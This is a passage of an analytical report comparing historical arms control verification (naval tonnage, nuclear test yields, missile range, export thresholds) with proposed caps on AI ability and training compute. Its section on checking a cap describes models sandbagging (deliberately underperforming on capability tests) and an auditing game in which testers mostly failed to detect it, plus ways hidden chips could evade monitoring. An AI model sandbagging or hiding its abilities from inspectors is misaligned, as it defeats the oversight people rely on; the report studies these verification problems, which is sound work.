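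The declared tonnage was never realistic. Japan's naval staff wanted 15 guns, a speed of 37 knots and strong armour, and Navypedia reports that the design had reached 9,500 tons in 1931. The staff also had the ships designed so that a dockyard could quickly replace their 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch ones. Japan made the change in 1939 and 1940, according to NavWeaps, when the treaties no longer applied to it. It had prepared a *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit, while appearing to comply.

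Hoffman writes that the false figures did not let Japan build more ships than the treaties allowed. That is true of heavy cruisers, whose number the 1930 treaty fixed, but it limited Japan's light cruisers only by their total tonnage, to 100,450 tons. Declaring the four ships of the *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons each instead of 11,500 would have saved Japan 12,000 tons, enough for another cruiser.

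Germany was not a party to the treaties but accepted the 35,000-ton limit through agreements with Britain. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship's standard displacement was about 41,000 tons, 17% over the limit. The United States also stretched the rules. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons each, and the limit for converted ships was 33,000. The US Navy claimed they qualified for an extra 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for protecting older ships against air and submarine attack.

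Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide excess weight of perhaps 30%, but that a larger excess would be increasingly obvious. This limited how much a country could gain by lying about weight. Hoffman found no sign that the extra tonnage in Japan's cruisers affected the outcome of any battle. But smaller violations were hard to challenge because, as Navy General Board notes, governments lacked the solid evidence they needed to accuse each other of cheating.

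### How one departure released everyone

Any of the five signatories could end the Washington treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of the conference negotiating a replacement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were sure they could win any race that followed.

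The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London treaty in March 1936. It lowered the gun limit for battleships from 16 inches to 14, but only if all the Washington powers accepted the change by 1 April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit went back to 16 inches. Britain had already begun its King George V class to the lower limit and kept the 14-inch guns. The United States had waited, so it could give its next battleships 16-inch guns.

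Under another clause, the signatories could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke them. In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and the three governments raised their own limit to 45,000. Academic.ru's *Second London Naval Treaty* notes that the American Iowa class used the full allowance.

The governments were right to suspect Japan but greatly underestimated what it was building. *Yamato* weighed about 64,000 tons by the treaty measure and had 18-inch guns. It did not violate the treaties, because Japan started construction in 1937, after its obligations had ended. Japan had begun designing the ship in 1934, the year it gave notice, so the notice period gave it time to finish the design as well as giving the other powers time to prepare.

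Few governments would sign a treaty that bound them while an outsider built whatever it liked, so an escape clause of some kind was probably unavoidable. But the clause also meant that the limits lasted only as long as the least willing power accepted them.

### Whether the treaties restrained anyone

Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that arms control mostly confirms decisions that governments have already made. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to assume there would be no major war for ten years. The US Congress was cutting the naval budget. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said there was no chance of building the fleet he had planned and that he wanted an opportunity to drop the plan.

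Money was short. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, point out that Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, but they also stress that British and Japanese leaders feared losing a race against American shipyards. President Harding privately told a journalist that the United States would race if the others refused to agree. On this view, the treaty worked because the strongest competitor offered to stop and could credibly threaten to keep building if the others refused.

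Hoffman argues that the treaties mainly restrained Japan. Congress paid for fewer ships than the treaties allowed, and by 1936 the United States was still more than 50,000 tons under its limit for carriers, while Japan built up to its own. He thinks that without the treaties, Japan would have gained more ground on rivals that were putting little effort into building ships. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) cites Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930 and later blamed Congress and the president, rather than the treaty, for the lack of new ships.

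Costlow replies that the treaties themselves discouraged spending, because Congress did not want to pay for ships that the next agreement might abolish. He quotes the historian John Maurer, who thinks Britain and the United States should have rearmed as soon as the system broke down. In 1941 Japan had a reason to attack before American shipyards caught up.

Lack of money explains the smaller fleets better than the smaller ships. A poor navy can still build one very large ship, as Britain was about to do before the conference. Instead, the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships and kept new ones near the agreed size for about 15 years. The treaties therefore seem to have limited quality, but at a time when the powers were short of money and fairly willing to cooperate.

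### Why Japan left

Japanese planners had calculated that they needed a fleet 70% as large as the American one to win a war in the western Pacific, but the treaty limited them to 60%. Under Lanchester's equations, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers. With ships of equal quality, a fleet 70% as large as its opponent's has 49% of the strength, and one 60% as large has only 36%. For Japan to fight to a draw at 60%, each of its ships would have had to be about 2.8 times as effective as an American one, and the limits on size and guns made that very hard.

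Katō Tomosaburō accepted the ratio because he expected Japan to do even worse in an open race. Naval Gazing supports this view, noting that Japan got 60% of America's tonnage with an economy only 18% as large. Many officers still saw the ratio as a humiliation. On the day Japan accepted it, a senior officer named Katō Kanji shouted, in tears, that as far as he was concerned, war with America had begun. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the first London treaty through.

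Japan's naval leaders came to believe in the 1930s that America's larger economy would not matter if its politicians refused to pay for ships. Maurer and Maurer write that American policy seemed to prove the Japanese leaders right for several years, because President Roosevelt held back on shipbuilding to try to bring Japan back to negotiations. He then ordered a huge fleet, and by 1939, according to Hoffman, the United States had more ships under construction than Japan.

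### What carries over to software

The naval treaties limited weight and gun size, which are only rough measures of how well a ship fights. Navies could still improve their torpedoes, crews and tactics, and Hoffman credits Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to such advantages. In this respect the treaties resemble an input cap on AI more than a performance cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the same problem with a ceiling on computing power, as does Aguirre. Finke thinks states could limit abilities directly, but notes that nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that withstands attempts to get around the definition.

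Inspectors can count computer chips, much as naval officers counted guns. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that several researchers favour limits on hardware for this reason. Measuring what a model can do is harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check independently, and that no comparable method can show in advance what harm an AI system might do. Nobody knows how much of a model's ability a developer could hide, whereas a navy could perhaps hide 30% of a ship's weight.

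Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison with weapons. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference. They also think that no treaty could limit computing power, and want the United States to deny advanced chips to its rivals instead. That policy also depends on tracking hardware, and they admit that smugglers already get around chip controls, but it does not require China's cooperation.

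Battleships were easier to limit than AI partly because only navies had a use for them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspections risk exposing a country's other secrets when a weapon is hard to tell apart from ordinary technology. The paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that stopping the development of superintelligence has a better chance because states could keep the computers for large training runs separate from those that run military AI.

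Software also changes much faster than ships. Japan needed a dockyard to give *Mogami* bigger guns, while a developer that had secretly trained a stronger model could put it on thousands of machines within hours. A battleship took about four years to build, so two years' notice left rivals some time to respond. For a limit on computing power, Finke recommends only four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a major data centre has taken about that long. He wants signatories to stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly starts to build.

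A limit on AI ability could also draw an objection like Japan's to the ratio. If every AI system had the same limit, the country with the most chips could still run the most copies. A country with fewer chips might refuse the limit, because better systems would be its only way to make up for running fewer copies.

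## Later limits on weapon and computer performance

The naval powers had no reliable way to weigh each other's ships. Governments had the same problem when they later limited the force of nuclear tests, the range of missiles and the speed of computers. The nuclear limit led to a dispute over measurement that lasted more than a decade. The two sides largely settled it by measuring each other's explosions.

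### A limit of 150 kilotons

In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries defined a kiloton as 10^12 calories of explosive energy.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the two sides arrived at the 150-kiloton limit. The US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Earthquake-monitoring stations outside the testing country could have verified compliance with any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons plans. The limit took effect only in 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger designs. The United States used the time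 to test warheads for its next generation of missiles.

### How a tremor gives a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. A distant station records the height of the wave, A, and the duration of one cycle, T. Seismologists then calculate a magnitude,

m = log(A/T) + B,

where the logarithm is to base 10 and B corrects for distance. They average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. For Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give

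m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. A small error in m becomes a large error in Y. If the magnitude is 0.1 too high, the inferred yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.75), or about 1.36. A 150-kiloton test then looks like one of 204 kilotons.

In the 1970s the United States did not know the yields of Soviet tests, so it estimated them with a formula fitted to its own tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave well. So an explosion at Semipalatinsk produces a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada.

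The Nevada relation is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y (Khalturin et al.). An explosion at Semipalatinsk exactly at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of about 6.08, which corresponds to 467 kilotons on the Nevada formula, about three times the limit.

American scientists had known about the problem since 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device under an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. They could estimate the necessary correction from surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, compared P waves with surface waves for 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, P waves gave yields three to four times as high as surface waves did. Subtracting about 0.45 from the P-wave magnitudes made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk, and a separate method based on the waves' travel times gave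 the same correction.

### The charge of cheating

As soon as the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring service began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government denied the charge. In 1977 the service's scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested because they did not want to risk underestimating Soviet tests. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government adopted a correction of 0.2 when the evidence already supported at least 0.4. With a slope of 0.75, the missing 0.2 would make a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 277 kilotons.

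During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found little support for these accusations. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the limit, and so did about as many American tests when measured the same way. If a country tests right at a limit, roughly half its tests will measure slightly over.

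Critics of the treaty had a better argument than the raw estimates. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any correction for the rock "at best an educated guess", but pointed out that Soviet tests in the same area share the same bias and can be compared with each other. The largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the signing. The later tests must have exceeded the limit if the earlier ones had already reached it, but nobody knew whether they had. The Soviet Union might instead have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site.

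Scientists who rejected the charge of Soviet cheating got different answers. With a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh still put five large Soviet tests at an average of about 175 kilotons. They thought the tests might have been slightly over the limit, or the formula slightly wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment printed another group's calculation, which put the six largest tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986 at an average of about 150 kilotons. The difference between 150 and 175 kilotons is only 0.05 units of magnitude, so seismology could rule out large violations but not a small excess.

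### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Officials usually described American yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. That was possible, but van der Vink and Paine point out that a country planning a 300-kiloton test would have only about one chance in 40 that it would measure 150 or less, and the same chance that it would measure more than 600.

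Repeated cheating is even riskier, because random errors tend to cancel. If each measurement is accurate to within a factor of K, the average of n independent measurements is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n). With K = 2, ten tests at 200 kilotons would give an average accurate to within a factor of about 1.25, or between 161 and 249 kilotons, a range clearly above the limit.

A wrong correction for the rock shifts every yield estimate the same way, so averaging them does not remove the error. Calibration can reduce it. One side explodes a device of known yield, and the other records the signal and adjusts its formula. The original treaty required both countries to exchange such data, but only after ratification. Some US senators would not ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough, and without ratification the United States did not get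 the data that would have improved its measurements. The exchange alone might not have satisfied them, since the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with CORRTEX. In this method, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. But for a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for large tests. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could be as accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

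Van der Vink and Paine think many officials preferred CORRTEX because it cannot detect a secret test, so arguing about it delayed a complete ban. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But a former Pentagon official said much the same in 1988, soon after leaving the government.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. At the Nevada test in August, CORRTEX, the American on-site method, reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. For the September test at Semipalatinsk, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint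 Verification*, very close to the on-site measurements. The White House still called CORRTEX "our preferred method" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988).

In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new rules that allowed both methods. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The end of the Cold War, as well as better measurement, made agreement easier. Later evidence supports the seismologists. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) reanalysed the old signals and found that a single formula closely fits the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

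### Missile range

The range of a missile is harder to measure than the force of an explosion. It depends on the weight of the warhead and the amount of fuel, and a country can test a missile at less than its full range. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 avoided most of this difficulty by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries listed the existing types by name, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

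Inspectors therefore had to count missiles and watch their destruction, but did not need to measure how far each one could fly. After 1991 a single missile of a listed type would have proved a violation. Inspectors still had to take some measurements, because one Soviet factory still made a permitted long-range missile with a first stage like that of a banned one. American inspectors stayed outside the factory's gates for years to check what came out.

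Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, partly because simple rules are easier to follow. But the INF ban covered only a band of ranges, so the parties had to determine the range of each new type of missile. In the 2010s the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres. Russia said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. The two countries never agreed on a test to settle this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

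The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement that seven governments announced in 1987, limits exports instead of arsenals. Its members are supposed to refuse almost all sales of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The payload figure was based on the weight of a fairly simple nuclear warhead.

A buyer can trade a missile's range against its payload. In the 1980s Iraq roughly doubled the 300-kilometre range of its Soviet-made Scud missiles by halving the one-ton warhead and adding fuel. Members are therefore supposed to judge a missile by every combination of range and payload it could achieve, not just the advertised one. The regime has no inspectors, so each government applies the rule to its own exporters. This makes measurement easier, because the manufacturer has the design data, but it also lets a government that wants the sale decide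 whether the missile is over the limit.

The same range and payload limits covered large drones, which few people had in mind in 1987. In 2020 the United States decided to be more lenient with drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, even if they exceeded those limits.

### Computer speed

During the 1990s American exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries. The government calculated each machine's speed from its design, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Anyone with the specifications could do the same calculation, so governments and manufacturers had little reason to dispute the result.

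Ordinary computers kept reaching the threshold. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the United States set it at 7,000 MTOPS in 1995. By 2002, after several increases, it was 190,000, a 27-fold rise, or a doubling about every 16 months. If the government had kept the old figure, it would soon have been licensing office equipment that buyers could get from many other countries. Buyers could also link permitted machines together to get much of the performance of a forbidden one.

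In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to scientific computing, and later raised the threshold for that measure repeatedly too. Its 2022 controls on AI chips combined a limit on arithmetic speed with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as its banned A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In 2023 the government rewrote the rule to cover the A800.

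A fixed ceiling on AI ability would come under the same pressure if reaching it kept getting cheaper. Repeatedly raising the ceiling would keep it from obstructing ordinary business, but it would then no longer be at human level.

### What made a limit checkable

The limits that governments could check had an agreed physical measure, a test that the other side could not fake, and a margin for error.

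The kiloton was a good measure because both sides defined it the same way and every explosion releases a definite amount of energy, but it missed much of what mattered. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the test treaties had not prevented new types of warhead. High yields also mattered less as missiles became more accurate. Finke expects a similar trade-off in deciding when to relax a limit on computing power for AI, because the conditions that are easiest to verify tend to be less accurate guides to the danger.

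Large nuclear tests were also very hard to disguise. A country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but the Office of Technology Assessment found no credible way to hide one above 10 kilotons. To learn whether a 300-kiloton design works at full power, a country has to explode it at full power, which produces seismic waves that other countries can detect. Missile tests are easier to disguise, because a short flight can still show that the engine and guidance work. An AI system is more like a missile in this respect, since it can do badly on a test and keep its full ability.

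The margin has to allow for honest mistakes as well as measurement errors. Designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Even with estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.3, one in 40 tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure above 195 without any cheating. A country that wanted 39 out of 40 tests to measure within the treaty's 150-kiloton limit would have to keep them to about 115 kilotons, almost a quarter below what the treaty allowed.

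## Checking and enforcing a cap on what a model can do

American and Soviet scientists could check the nuclear test limit once they had measured each other's explosions. Nobody has a comparable way to measure an AI system's ability, so an inspector enforcing a performance cap would have to rely on tests. Every step of the testing can go wrong: choosing a group of people as the human standard, choosing the tasks, getting the best performance out of the model, comparing the scores, and deciding whether the developer may use the model.

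### Choosing the people and the tasks

If an inspector caps a model at the best score any human gets on a test, the cap depends on how many people the inspector can afford to recruit. Suppose that professional programmers average 50 points and that their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12. The best score will be about 68 among 10 programmers, 80 among 100 and 89 among 1,000. A percentile avoids this problem, since the 95th percentile is about 70 however many people take the test, but somebody still has to choose the percentile. The inspector also has to decide how long people get and what software they may use. Programmers who use an AI assistant no longer set a purely human standard, and programmers who work without one may become hard to find.

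Choosing the tasks is harder because a model's abilities are so uneven. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent as one of their tests. A small model scored 97%, better than some much larger ones.

Suppose the cap is 70 in every field, and a model scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in long-term planning. The model passes if the inspector averages the two scores, which gives 67.5, but fails if the cap applies to each field separately. Averaging would let a developer sell a model with superhuman mathematical ability as long as it planned badly. Applying the cap to each field would ban today's leading models and, if taken literally, pocket calculators, because they are better than people at arithmetic.

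Chance adds more error. A model that can solve 70% of all the problems in a field will usually score between 61% and 79% on a sample of 100. Narrowing that range to two points either way takes about 2,000 problems. That is practical with multiple-choice questions but not with projects that take an engineer a week, because people have to do the same projects to set the standard.

### Getting the model's best performance

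A cap limits the most a model can do, but a test shows only what the model did on one occasion, under one set of conditions, so its score is a minimum. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test, and an inspector can't know when the model has reached that point. McFadyen and colleagues found that just allowing more tokens can raise a model's score.

Companies usually want their models to score high, so they work hard on elicitation. Under a cap, a developer close to the limit gains from a low score instead. The danger is *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. A developer might arrange it, or a model might do it without being asked.

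Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a game to find out whether testers would notice models scoring below their real ability. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed in this way on some tests, and the other three were honest, though some had harmless quirks that might look suspicious. A second team of about the same size had to tell which were which. It had full copies of the models and a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

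In the first round, the testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different instructions and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and they confidently judged only one model fit for use, which was in fact underperforming. In the second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

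The training worked much better than that score suggests. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored both underperforming models to full performance. The testers missed one of the two because they ran out of time before trying this on the test where it was holding back. Training also raised some honest models' scores, which made those models look as if they had been underperforming on purpose.

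Such false alarms matter less for enforcing a cap than for catching a dishonest developer. An inspector enforcing a cap needs to know what the model can do, and a model that improves after one example can evidently do more than it first showed. A cap at human level has the further advantage that people can write worked examples for any task up to that level. But the examples have to match the test. When Taylor and colleagues trained the models on different tests, the hidden performance did not come back, so an inspector would find only the abilities they had thought to look for.

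The experiment covered only ten models, including five from a practice game, and used one team of testers, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. Taylor and colleagues warn that their underperforming models may have been easier to restore than a model that holds back for reasons of its own. On the other hand, one team was trying hard to fool the other, and accidental underperformance may be easier to spot. Better probes would help, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary in reliability from model to model and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

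### Deciding, and checking again

Suppose the inspector tests 50 fields, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a model that is exactly at the cap. If the errors are independent, such a model has a 92% chance of failing at least one test. The inspector can reduce this to about 5% by lowering each test's chance of a wrongful failure to 0.1%. But then, on a 100-question test with a cap of 70, a model fails only if it scores above 84, so a model whose true level is 84 passes about half the time.

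When a model fails inspection, it is also late to act, because the model already exists. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a government may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but a few chips can run it. Barnett therefore considers it much easier to prevent a dangerous model than to contain one.

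A model that passes an inspection could still exceed the cap later, because repeated attempts with a good verifier, new tools and further training can all raise what it achieves. Inspectors would therefore have to approve the whole product and test it again after every substantial change.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that the developer uses the same model they tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using protected areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. Inspectors could then confirm that the code and weights in use match the ones they tested. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government. They also think model testing is still too immature to establish many of the properties inspectors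 would care about.

### Limiting computing power instead

In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write that they would rather limit what a trained system can do. They chose to limit computing power instead because an inspector can measure it before training starts. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

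The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer has to show inspectors its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models has a lower limit, 10^23, because many of those models are already strong. The draft lets people keep using models that were already over the main limit. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 of these, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24.

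The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored building. The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An unmonitored cluster would therefore take a long time to break the main limit.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban training above a stated amount of computing power. One sets the limit at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two, including Aguirre's, at 10^27. None of these limits corresponds to human level. They differ by up to a factor of a thousand, partly because the proposals have different aims and partly because people know so little about which amount of computation leads to which abilities.

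### Why a fixed ceiling permits more each year

The draft treaty's ceilings, like Aguirre's, would have to come down as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount they need falls by a factor of g each year, after t years a ceiling of C operations allows an ability that would have taken C × g^t operations at the start. To keep the permitted ability constant, regulators would have to lower the ceiling to C/g^t by then.

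Estimates of g range from about 3 to 60. The usual figure is 3, from data on models up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, fits a line through those that reached it with the least computation. This gives a g of 16 or 60, depending on how one combines the lines, and a forecast of about 20 for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about 10, with a likely range of 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives 3.2 from the falling price of running open models, after subtracting the effect of better hardware.

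The table applies four of these rates to the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations.

| Yearly fall in computation needed (g) | Ceiling that would hold ability constant after three years | Years until a one-week run on 16 H100s matches the original ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10^21 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could, within about four years, produce in a week what the treaty was meant to ban. At the faster rates, this would take one or two years, which is barely enough time to negotiate a new ceiling.

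The data behind these estimates are poor. Epoch AI notes that some of the lines were fitted to only a handful of models and that a few imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Direct comparisons are easier to trust. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as the much older GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, an academic test, which suggests a g of 2 to 5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale and finds that ability at a fixed training budget rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year. It treats models within about 0.3 units of each other as roughly equal.

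An agreement might slow this drift. Part of the gain comes from distillation, and a halt would mean no new, stronger models to distil. Some improvements also help more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, a newer network design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so developers under a low ceiling might miss much of the benefit. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, so limiting it may slow the discovery of better methods. Nobody knows by how much, because no such limit has existed.

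### Keeping track of known chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems. Inspectors have to keep the chips they know about from doing forbidden work, stop newly made chips from disappearing, and find chips that someone has already hidden.

For known chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre records what its chips do, inspectors check the records, and the owner shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a banned training run. The checks have to be very thorough. In a month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million hours of chip time. If inspectors can account for 99% of it, the other 1% is enough for about 2.6 × 10^23 operations at half speed, so the owner could complete a banned run in four months.

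Inspectors could test the records by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They see more promise in restricting the cables that connect chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer users' questions. If groups of, say, 128 chips had only slow connections to the outside, they could serve customers but would be very inefficient in a larger training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. The method would become weaker if researchers learned to train models over slow connections, so the draft treaty would restrict that research too.

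Other proposals build the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small security processor to every AI chip. The processor could report on the chip's work or block forbidden uses. Governments would worry that the processor's designer had left a backdoor in it. One solution is for two rival blocs to supply a processor each, and for the chip to lock down if the two processors disagree.

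Someone might still tamper with the devices in the factory, so Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample. Examining one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance if there are 100. A secret training project would need many compromised devices and would run a serious risk of discovery, but a thief who wanted to copy one powerful model out of a protected data centre might need only one, which sampling would probably miss.

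The draft treaty adopts an estimate that hardware that could resist a government is probably two to five years away. Until then, the draft relies on on-site inspectors and cameras, and on switching off chips whose activity the inspectors can't identify.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could manage both known and new chips, since in the worst case they could cut the power or stop production.

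### Finding hidden chips

Enforcement fails first on chips that are already hidden, because smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. For each size of site, the table shows what it looks like from outside, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long it would take to reach the draft treaty's ceiling if its chips ran at half their top speed.

| Size in H100s | What an observer might see | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
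|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a surprisingly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Air-cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample that drew more than that, but missed all four that drew less. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could finish a banned training run in under two weeks. If training methods become ten times more efficient in a year, 100 chips could then do the same.

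Sales records, electricity bills and informers could help trace AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They don't cover legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

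Under the draft treaty, inspectors can demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the treaty's executive council has to approve every such inspection unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would also keep using their own spies and satellites to gather evidence. If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, and the draft allows sabotage or military strikes on data centres as a last resort, though a government would want much stronger evidence than a suspicious-looking building before attacking a nuclear power.

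### Restricting research

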